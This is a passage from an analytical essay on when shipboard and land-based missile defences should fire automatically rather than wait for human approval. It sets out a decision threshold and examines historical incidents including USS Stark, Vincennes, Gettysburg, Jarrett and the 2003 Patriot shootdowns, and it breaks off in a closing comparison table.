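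So automatic fire can be worthwhile even when nearly all the tracks that meet the criteria are harmless. But wrongly engaging 5 of every 100 harmless tracks would be intolerable in peacetime, when there are no missiles to intercept.

The rule includes only the added wrongful engagements, those a person would have prevented, because wrongful engagements also happen in manual mode. According to National Security Journal, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx was in manual mode when it shot down an American A-6 during a 1996 exercise.

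The gain from automatic fire also depends on which mode the gun would otherwise be in. Unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that even in manual mode the gun should have sounded an alarm when its radar was tracking something. An operator who gets an alarm will stop some missiles without automatic fire, so the gain is smaller than it would be if the gun were otherwise in standby.

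The threshold moves a long way when the values change.

| Situation | Values changed | Automatic pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | None | 4% |
| Better identification of friends | Added error 0.01 | 0.8% |
| Single slow missile, alert operator | Gain 0.1 | 20% |
| Wrongful engagement kills an airliner | Lf 784 | 40% |
| Slow drones that resemble aircraft | Gain 0.1, added error 0.2 | 50% |

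The attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 another American warship, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) examines the shootdown. Counting only deaths and setting the loss on the Stark at 100 gives a figure of 784 for the airliner. A captain near a busy civilian air route should therefore want much stronger evidence of an attack before enabling automatic fire, or firing criteria that an airliner cannot meet.

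The case for automatic fire is also weaker for drones, at least when they come one at a time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than nine minutes to cover 27.6 kilometres, so an operator usually has time to think, and may need it. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes a serving officer who found missiles from Yemen easy to recognise but complained that "all these drones just act like airplanes". Automatic fire becomes more useful again against a large swarm, because the operator runs out of time. Better identification, which Gainey wants, would also lower the threshold for enabling automatic fire, by reducing the risk of firing on the wrong target.

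Nobody publishes real values for any of these quantities, but one can see roughly how p behaves over a deployment. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance destroyed 16 attackers during a 12-month deployment that ended in November 2026, but it does not name the weapons. If all 16 would have met a Phalanx's criteria, 384 harmless qualifying tracks over the year, or about one a day, would have brought p down to 4%. Spruance was sailing with an aircraft carrier and its air wing, so one a day seems plausible. On these assumptions, automatic fire all year would have been a poor choice, although it could have been a very good one on the days when Iran was attacking.

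The weak point in the case for manual mode is that nobody outside the navies knows how many harmless tracks meet the gun's firing criteria. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, in the nine months before the attack Iraq had flown 330 missions like the one that hit the Stark. One attack on an American warship in roughly 330 flights is 0.3%, far below the threshold. But most of those aircraft would never have come within the gun's range, and the gun would have had to judge only the objects that did. Very few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship just above the waves. If the criteria are tight enough, p could be high even in a quiet month, and Brindel's caution would have been misplaced. He evidently thought enough friendly aircraft could meet the criteria to matter.

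### From threat condition to mode

No console displays the probability of an attack, so a captain relies on the threat condition, a declared state of readiness that reflects commanders' estimate of it. American forces commonly label these conditions by colour, with white meaning that an attack is unlikely, yellow that it is probable and red that it is imminent or under way. A simple scheme would keep the gun in standby under white, manual under yellow and automatic under red. The real orders are not public and are probably more complicated.

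Suppose that each month a ship in quiet waters meets 200 harmless qualifying tracks and has a one-in-fifty chance of meeting one missile. Then p is about 0.01%, and automatic fire makes no sense. If the captain then learns from intelligence that launch crews are preparing on a nearby coast, and expects two missiles and ten harmless tracks that day, p is about 17%, well above 4%.

Commanders can raise p further, and make automatic fire safer, by reducing the number of harmless tracks. Once they have declared a threat, they can keep helicopters on deck, send friendly jets home by agreed routes and warn civilian aircraft away.

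An attack can also bring many friendly aircraft into the area. At Hormuz, helicopters and other American aircraft were supporting the destroyers from overhead. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a Houthi drone and missile attack on its carrier group, according to Ziezulewicz. In such cases, the threat condition may correctly indicate that missiles are coming without indicating how many friendly aircraft are in the way.

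### When the warning is late or wrong

The scheme works only if the captain is warned before the missile comes over the horizon. After that, he has at most 92 seconds to decide whether to enable automatic fire, and that decision takes almost as long as deciding whether to approve the shot. Summers estimated that even if the Stark's radar had picked up the missiles, Brindel would have had about 60 seconds to accept, against all previous experience, that an attack was coming, warn his crew and switch the gun over. Brindel said his crew was in the middle of switching it when the first missile hit.

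The people at the consoles also have to know the declared condition. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Stark's weapons control officer believed the ship was in "Condition-III/White" and so had not set up his console for yellow. Condition III means that a third of the crew is at battle stations, and the colour shows the threat level, so a ship can have the right number of people on watch and still be unready.

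False alarms damage the scheme in a different way. In the earlier example of a day with two expected missiles and ten harmless tracks, if only one such warning in twenty is correct, the captain should expect a tenth of a missile for every ten harmless tracks, which makes p about 1%. Automatic fire is then no longer worthwhile, even though the threat condition is the same colour.

A warning can also stay in force for so long that it stops being informative. An officer told Ziezulewicz that crews in the Red Sea worked under high stress from the time they entered the area until they left, which could be months later. During that time a ship may face a few hours of real attack and thousands of hours of ordinary traffic. If the condition is the same throughout, p has to be averaged over the whole period. Another officer described long streaks of radar clutter that look like something approaching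 the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He worried that crews who routinely dismiss them could also dismiss a missile.

A crew can do better by also reacting to what a particular aircraft does. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that the officer in charge on the Stark should have put the Phalanx on automatic when the Iraqi jet turned towards the ship. That was four minutes before the first impact, which is much more useful than 92 seconds. One objection is that such behaviour had usually been harmless. Summers notes that Iraqi and Iranian aircraft had often locked their radars onto American ships and always veered off when warned.

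But the crew did not have to be sure of an attack to prepare for one. Three days earlier, an Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the Coontz's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship, and the crew had lost very little by getting ready. Automatic fire is riskier than any of those steps, but enabling it for a few minutes endangers only the aircraft that come close in that time, provided someone remembers to switch the gun back.

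## What has gone wrong when people had to decide?

The crew of USS Stark picked up the attacking Iraqi jet on radar eleven minutes before the first missile hit, but fired nothing. People often cite the case to argue for letting a ship's gun fire by itself. But in three other cases, the people in charge decided to shoot, and they hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

### USS Stark: a gun left in standby

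On 17 May 1987 the Stark was on patrol in international waters in the central Persian Gulf. From about 20:00 an American radar plane was reporting the position of an Iraqi Mirage to the ships in the area. At 20:15 Captain Brindel stopped in the combat information centre and told the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence when the captain is elsewhere, to keep a close eye on it. The table shows what happened next, as reconstructed by investigators for the Department of the Navy, with some ranges from the U.S. Naval Institute. (Miles in this section are nautical miles of 1.85 kilometres when they refer to ships and aircraft at sea.)

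| Time | The Iraqi jet | On board the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Flying south | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet. The senior technician lets him go, but nobody tells the officers on watch. |
| 20:58 | 70 miles away | The ship's radar picks up the jet. The captain has just gone to his cabin. |
| 21:02 | Briefly locks its radar onto the ship | A petty officer predicts that the jet will pass within four miles. |
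| 21:03 | 43 miles away | He asks to send a radio warning. The tactical action officer answers "No, wait". |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn. |
| 21:07 | Fires its first missile from 22.5 miles | A lookout reports a bright light, at first mistaken for a surface contact. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain, but nobody can find him. |
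| 21:08 | Fires its second missile | The crew sends its first radio warnings. A sailor goes outside to arm the chaff launchers, which takes 45 seconds. |
| 21:09 | About 10 miles away | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the tactical action officer does not get the message. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

The Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack. The investigators found that neither the lieutenant in charge nor the senior technician had even switched it to manual. A sailor had gone to look for the missing operator at 21:04, but the operator's post was still empty when the missile hit.

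The weapons control console was also effectively unstaffed. When the tactical action officer told a junior officer to take it over, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there. He had come in a few minutes earlier about an administrative matter and had not asked what was going on. The junior officer had to ask him to get up, and was still getting the console ready when the jet fired its second missile.

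The watch had reasons to take the jet seriously. Iraqi aircraft had flown attack runs against shipping in the central Gulf on 13 and 14 May, and two more that morning. The day before, Brindel had attended an intelligence briefing on the earlier runs. But he and his officers had been told that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, and that the danger was an indiscriminate attack. The tactical action officer gave little or no weight to that possibility. He and his team assumed that the jet would fly past, and they prepared to collect data for the report they would have to file.

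The rules of engagement allowed the crew to act. They required the captain to protect his ship, and one passage read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew could have radioed a warning, turned the ship or manned the consoles without deciding to shoot.

### Which account of the switch is right?

Brindel told reporters that his crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit. His account must have come from someone else, because the investigators placed him in his cabin until the first impact, and he reached the combat information centre only around the time of the second.

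The Naval Institute gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun into standby at 21:08, which would mean it had been off until then. The three versions might be compatible if someone started the procedure and didn't finish it, but the Navy's released findings do not mention such an attempt, and censors blacked out the investigators' opinions. The Navy's version is the best supported, because its investigators questioned the people at the consoles. The disagreement makes little difference to the outcome, since in all three versions the gun never reached a setting in which it could fire.

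### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

It might have, if someone had enabled it when the jet turned, because the operator's absence would then have mattered much less.

There are several reasons to doubt that the gun would have stopped both missiles:

- They approached from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, which the Naval Institute puts near the limit of the gun's arc of fire. The ship never turned to give the gun a clearer view.
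- The gun had intermittently failed one of its routine tests, because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures how high the barrels are pointing. Brindel knew of the fault but had not formally reported it. His combat systems officer had told him that the gun would still work in an emergency setting that overrides such faults.
- The crew had not fired the gun for calibration or training since 22 March, and was overdue to do so. Some of them wrongly believed that they could fire it only in areas set aside for gunnery.

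The failure to change the mode was also partly a result of the other failures. Brindel believed the ship was in Condition III Yellow, while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was in Condition III White. Standby is a sensible setting for someone who thinks an attack is unlikely. Nobody corrected the mistake, and the people who might have switched the gun out of standby as the jet closed in had missed its turn.

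This limits what we can conclude from the Stark case about human approval. Automatic fire makes up for an operator who is absent or slow once a missile is on its way, but not for a crew that leaves the gun in standby because it doesn't believe an attack is coming.

### INS Hanit: a missile nobody expected

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx and Barak interceptor missiles, but neither stopped the missile.

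By most accounts the Hanit's crew had not activated the missile defences, mainly because the Israeli navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon. Some press accounts added that Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and the crew did not want to endanger them, the same reason Brindel gave for avoiding automatic mode. Public accounts differ on which systems were off and who had decided it, so it is unclear how long the crew had or what they could see on their screens. This makes the case weaker evidence than the Stark. But the ship was off a hostile coast in a shooting war, so if its crew did leave the defences off, even open war does not always lead people to enable them.

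### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The Department of Defense's investigators listed the Stark attack among the things that influenced the captain, Will Rogers.

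Rogers decided to fire, and the cruiser's crew launched two long-range missiles only after he had turned a firing key. The ship also had two Phalanx guns. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. It had no part in the accident, and the airliner was well beyond its range.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and the missiles hit it seven minutes and eight seconds after it first appeared on the ship's radar. While Rogers was deciding, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had sent books and equipment flying around the combat information centre.

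He was given wrong information about the aircraft in two important respects, the first of which was its identity. A sailor checking IFF replies saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced a possible F-14. His equipment picked up replies from a distance he chose, which did not change automatically as the aircraft moved, and he had left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought that the military code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far over the water. The ship's main computer had recorded only a civilian code from the airliner.

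The second error concerned the airliner's altitude. The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet (4,100 metres), but from about 15 miles out a petty officer repeatedly reported over the crew's voice circuit that it was descending. The investigators suggested that he had confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. The large screens in front of the senior officers did not show altitude. Each console had a small readout that did, but the officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report without looking at his.

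Two Navy medical specialists offered a psychological explanation they called scenario fulfilment. Once a person is convinced that a fighter is attacking, he may unconsciously distort new information to fit. This is plausible, but they based it on interviews with people who already knew what they had done. It does not explain why several others also remembered a descending aircraft, unless they were repeating what they had heard.

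The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. He pointed out that much of what Rogers knew was true and worrying. The aircraft was flying towards his ship during a battle, had come from a military airfield and was not answering radio warnings.

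There is good evidence that a crew could have judged the aircraft correctly in the time available. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that it was no threat because of its course, the absence of fighter radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the behaviour of earlier flights. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. Sides had an easier task, however, because the airliner was not heading towards it and it was not fighting gunboats.

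The crew's recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft and vessels by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf every week, but crews mostly challenged what already looked suspicious, so someone judging by these figures would conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military.

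Rogers did show restraint. He had told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited until it was 10 miles away. At the airliner's speed, that gave him about another minute and a half. Another officer had already stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised his hand to acknowledge him. The extra time didn't help, because the false reports of a descent came in during it.

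Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on what he had been told, but also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's data. This finding complicates the view that human approval is a safeguard against a faulty machine. An automatic rule to fire only on low, fast tracks with no civilian code would have spared the airliner, but a rule to fire on anything the crew had labelled an F-14 would not have, because the crew had mislabelled the airliner.

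### Yuugiri: an order given too early

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft instead of the target the aircraft was towing, an error that time pressure cannot explain. The ship was taking part in a naval exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri's crew rescued them.

According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), a Japanese navy official initially said that a mechanical problem might have been responsible, and the two navies stopped their ships' live firing. Four months later, the inquiry found instead that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The inquiry also faulted the captain for not noticing the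 mistake.

Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives enough detail to work out how early the order was. The A-6 was flying at 700 feet (about 210 metres) and 340 knots, or 175 metres a second. The target, a tube two metres long and 18 centimetres across, was 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, or 31 to 34 seconds at that speed. A Phalanx usually opens fire at about 3.6 kilometres. If the plane and target were flying more or less straight at the ship, the target was still more than 9 kilometres away when the plane came within that range. The gun could have hit only the plane at that point, and the crew needed to wait about half a minute for the target to come within range.

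The newspaper's account of the inquiry does not confirm National Security Journal's report that the gun was in manual mode, although an order to fire fits manual mode better than automatic. The account also leaves out what was on the operator's screen. The approaching A-6 would have met the gun's criteria, and an operator expecting a target could easily have taken a recommendation to fire as confirmation that the A-6 was the target.

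The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that the camera on later guns helps crews to avoid friendly fire. It might well have prevented this accident, because an A-6 is easy to tell apart from a two-metre tube. But the Yuugiri's crew could already check where the pilot was by asking him, and the gunnery officer didn't wait for that check.

### USS Gettysburg: believing broken equipment

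On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first brought down one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The public accounts do not specify which mode the ship's Aegis system was in, but investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, which suggests human approval rather than automatic fire. The time he had to decide is also not public. The two launches came within about a minute of each other.

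The Gettysburg's screens labelled the jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. According to Marine Corps Times, earlier events that evening had made the mistake more likely. The carrier's jets had attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours. Later, people on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which would have meant that anything still flying towards the ships was hostile.

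The IFF equipment that should have corrected them had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was failing that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Navy later found that the IFF fault was partly a software problem that also affected other types of ship, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the accident.

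The Vincennes's officers did not check the accurate data they had, while people on the Gettysburg trusted bad data. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised crew members up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. More trust in the computer, the obvious remedy for the Vincennes accident, would have made the Gettysburg accident more likely. Crews need a way to tell when their equipment is wrong, but on the Gettysburg, reports of failing equipment had not been properly passed up the chain.

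Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and they did not excuse it on account of his equipment. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him recover. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion in the carrier group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the last meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

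People were also slow to correct the mistake. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that the supposed missile had a blue symbol, the colour for friendly forces. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that the ship had fired. The War Zone adds that people called for a ceasefire, but that others ignored or did not hear them.

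A faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, whose crew had only seconds between realising that the missile was coming for them and ejecting. An order given almost at once might have prevented the second launch. The rest of the five minutes mattered for the third jet and for anyone else still waiting to land. The delay is hard to blame on the speed of the weapons, because the people involved had been told what was happening but nobody was prepared to act on it.

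### Too late, too slow or wrong

These failures differ in where the human decision went wrong. A crew may enable its defence too late, take too long to decide once the defence is ready, or decide in time but wrongly.

| Ship | Mode or form of control | Time available | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Phalanx in standby | 4 minutes from the jet's turn | Enabled too late |
| Hanit | Defences reportedly inactive | Unclear | Enabled too late |
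| Vincennes | Captain approved the shot | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Decided wrongly |
| Yuugiri | Officer ordered fire, reportedly in manual | No attack under way, so no need to hurry | Decided wrongly |
| Gettysburg | Captain decided; Aegis mode not public | Not public | Decided wrongly, then too slow to stop |

None of these five ships clearly shows an operator taking too long to approve a shot, which is the usual argument against requiring human approval. The Stark's officers were slow about nearly everything, but they never had a weapon ready and a shot to approve. The Gettysburg's crew was slow to stop the wrong shots after somebody had approved them.

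Five well-known cases are far too few to show that slow approval is rare. Navies publicise disasters more readily than near misses, and an inquiry may not record that an operator hesitated for three seconds. Slow approval is still worth worrying about, because a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound leaves little time to respond. But that concern rests mostly on calculation, and the accidents mostly involved crews who misjudged whether they were under attack. The crew of the Stark, and probably that of the Hanit, did not recognise a real threat, and the other three crews fired at aircraft that were not attacking them.

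The most useful step on both ships would have been a brief check with a source the crew already had. The Vincennes crew could have checked the altitude readout, and the Yuugiri crew could have checked with the A-6's pilot. Faster approval would not have corrected either mistake. Requiring a person's approval creates an opportunity for such a check but does not ensure that anyone makes it.

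## What has gone wrong when the defence fired automatically?

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired by itself at chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had launched to decoy a missile. Missouri was in the line of fire and was hit.

The burst hurt nobody. *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a U.S. Department of Defense study of depleted uranium, puts Jarrett two to three miles off Missouri's port side. Missouri's former second-in-command estimated that four rounds hit the ship. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then, so all but one bounced off and left dents. The other pierced thin metal and passed through a guest cabin.

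### One missile alarm or two?

Popular accounts usually place the accident during a real missile attack. In Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an Iraqi battery fires two Silkworm missiles at 04:52. One crashes into the sea and the other heads for Missouri at 605 knots. Missouri's crew launches chaff, Jarrett's gun fires at the chaff, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shoots the missile down. The Pentagon's version is much the same.

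The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate alarms. In the first, before dawn, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but none fired. Jarrett's gun did not fire either, because the missile was out of range. The second alarm came in the afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well on shore, and another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, reported the smoke as a probable missile launch. Missouri's crew launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun fired at it.

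The official records do not settle the matter. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendix H* lists items from the US Navy's daily reports, each current as of 6 a.m. The entry for 25 February covers the missile attack, which had happened about an hour before that cutoff. Neither that entry nor the next day's mentions Jarrett firing, but the list is explicitly a selection. Cox (2021), in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, describes the missile attack but omits the accident, although he was the Navy's director of history. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Missouri III (BB-63)* also describes the attack without mentioning the accident, and seems to date the attack two days too early.

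The version with two alarms is more convincing. A video shot inside Missouri shows the crew bracing for a missile twice. The Pentagon's account relies on the executive officer's recollections and appears in a study whose authors had little reason to care about the time of day. Missouri's crew launched countermeasures during both alarms, so a witness could easily have remembered them as one.

If there were two alarms, automatic fire did nothing against the real missile, then hit a friendly ship when there was no missile. The first mistake was human, because someone mistook smoke for a launch. Missouri's crew reacted sensibly to the warning, but their reaction put a new radar target in front of a gun set to fire automatically. An operator in manual mode could have asked what the new target was, but during a missile alarm he might still have approved the shot.

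### Did the gun malfunction?

The Pentagon blames an unexplained malfunction. It is hard to tell whether this means something broke or only that the gun did something its crew did not want.

A chaff cloud drifts with the wind, at perhaps 10 metres a second, so a sensible minimum speed in the engagement criteria should exclude it. The crew may have set the minimum too low, the radar may have measured the speed of the fibres wrongly as they burst out of their canister, or a component may have failed. No public inquiry explains which. A crew can repair a broken part, but if the gun was working properly, any ship that launches chaff near an automatic gun takes the same risk.

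The system chose the wrong target, and the published engagement sequence also has no step that checks what is behind the target. Engineers can stop a gun from firing at parts of its own ship because those parts stay in the same place, but a neighbouring ship moves. Missouri was two to three nautical miles (3.7 to 5.6 kilometres) away. That is far beyond the gun's effective range, but its rounds can travel 5.5 kilometres, which covers all but the top of that span.

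### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima

A stray burst had killed someone sixteen months earlier. On 11 October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso and the assault ship USS Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. At about 16:30, fire from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people on Iwo Jima. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the ship's navigator, died, and the other sailor survived. (Many later accounts give the date as 10 October, but the Navy announced at the time that Kirtley had died on the Wednesday, which was the 11th.)

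The usual explanation is that the gun had already hit a target drone, and that its computer treated the falling wreck as a continuing threat and fired at it again, with Iwo Jima behind it. In its first statement, the Navy confirmed only that objects from El Paso's gun had hit the two sailors. It did not mention a drone or the gun's mode, and the detailed findings of any inquiry are hard to find. The drone explanation is therefore plausible but poorly documented.

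It does fit the way the gun works. A damaged drone that keeps gliding towards the ship may not vanish from the radar or change course abruptly enough to count as destroyed.

The fall also makes the shot more dangerous. Suppose the drone is a kilometre away and 200 metres up. The barrels point about 11 degrees above the horizon, and rounds that miss pass high over any ship nearby. When the drone has fallen to 20 metres, the barrels are almost level, and rounds that miss fly at the height of a ship's bridge. A person watching the exercise would have known that the drone was no longer a threat and where the other ship was, but in automatic mode he would have had to notice the second engagement and stop it within a second or two.

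### A Patriot battery that did not fire

Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. Before that, the system's best-known failure was a missed interception. On the same day as the Jarrett accident, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 27 American soldiers by Cox's count. A Patriot battery covering the area never engaged the missile.

In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic. Each count was therefore wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second. The battery had been running for around 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so its clock was off by about a third of a second:

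3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than 500 metres in that time. After first detecting an object, the radar looked for it again where the computer predicted it would be. By then the prediction was too inaccurate, so the computer found nothing there and dropped the track. Changing the mode would not have helped, because an operator cannot approve a shot at a target that the computer has discarded.

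### The Tornado: a crew that trusted the label

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base there. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on the screen with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The target seemed to be heading straight for them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

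The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of the way it was flying and its lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq could use. Aircraft normally launch these missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly in that war, so almost anything that met the criteria was bound to be friendly. The one such missile known to have struck a Patriot battery came from an American F-16, whose pilot thought an enemy radar had locked onto him.

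Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery could send the encrypted military query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler query that might have served as a second check. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area.

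The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors. Here the word means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and does not indicate who released the missile.

The British inquiry, which examined the Tornado shoot-down in detail, describes the Patriot crew launching the missile themselves. On that evidence, a person approved the shot, persuaded by the label the system had automatically given the aircraft. People still often cite the Tornado as a victim of automatic fire. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, has written that Patriot operators in the 2003 shoot-downs had only ten seconds to veto the computer, which would be human-on-the-loop control.

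The board found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general types of threat but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile as its flight path changed. They had no way of knowing this, and waiting would have been frightening because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

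### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, gives the most detailed public account in his book *Army of None* (2018). As he tells it, the accident happened roughly like this:

1. A ballistic missile appeared on the Patriot screens. There was no such missile, and the track probably came from interference between radars.
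2. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were in standby, so nothing could fire.
3. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, in case the crew had to engage.
4. Once the launchers were ready, nothing was left to hold back the automatic sequence, and the computer launched two missiles. Nobody had given an order to fire.
5. White's aircraft was in the area where the missiles were searching for their target, and they homed in on it.

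This is mode confusion, because the people involved misjudged how the system, in its current mode, would respond to their next action. Patriot had one setting for who approved a launch and another for whether the launchers could fire. While the launchers were in standby, automatic mode had no visible effect, and the battery would have seemed safe. The order to ready the launchers was meant to prepare for a decision, but in automatic mode it let the system fire without one. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left the decision to the crew.

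In the shorter official descriptions, the system mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. If that is right, better criteria might have saved White, since an aircraft and a falling missile move very differently. In Scharre's version, the computer need not have misjudged the aircraft, and the remedy would be to filter out false tracks and keep the battery out of automatic mode. His account is the main source for the claim that an order to ready the launchers set off the launch. The claim fits what is publicly known about the system, but no public official document describes the sequence in as much detail.

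### What the American reviews found

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot, which found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had prepared for, when crews would have no time to deliberate, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

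It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed badly in training exercises for years, and it could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem. Batteries exchanged too little information with one another and with other sensors, so each relied heavily on its own radar.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, examined the Patriot accidents for the Army and later discussed them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed the Army for automating one function after another without working out what the crew was still supposed to do. Crews trained largely through drills, which taught them to follow procedures but not to recognise when the computer was wrong. Tests before the war had already shown that the system sometimes classified aircraft as missiles, but the Army did not fix the problem or make sure that crews knew about it.

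Bode and Watts argue that meaningful human control requires operators to understand how a system makes its targeting decisions, including known weaknesses such as trouble classifying tracks. This is reasonable, but it would have helped the two crews to different degrees. The crew that launched at the Tornado had a minute to doubt the label, while the F/A-18 crew, by Scharre's account, did not know there was anything to doubt until the missiles had launched.

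### Different causes, different remedies

Only two of the four shoot-downs and stray bursts look clearly automatic, and one of those two rests mainly on Scharre's account.

| Case | Mode | What released the shot | What the system treated as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Reportedly automatic | Reportedly the gun's computer | Reportedly a falling drone |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | The gun's computer | Chaff |
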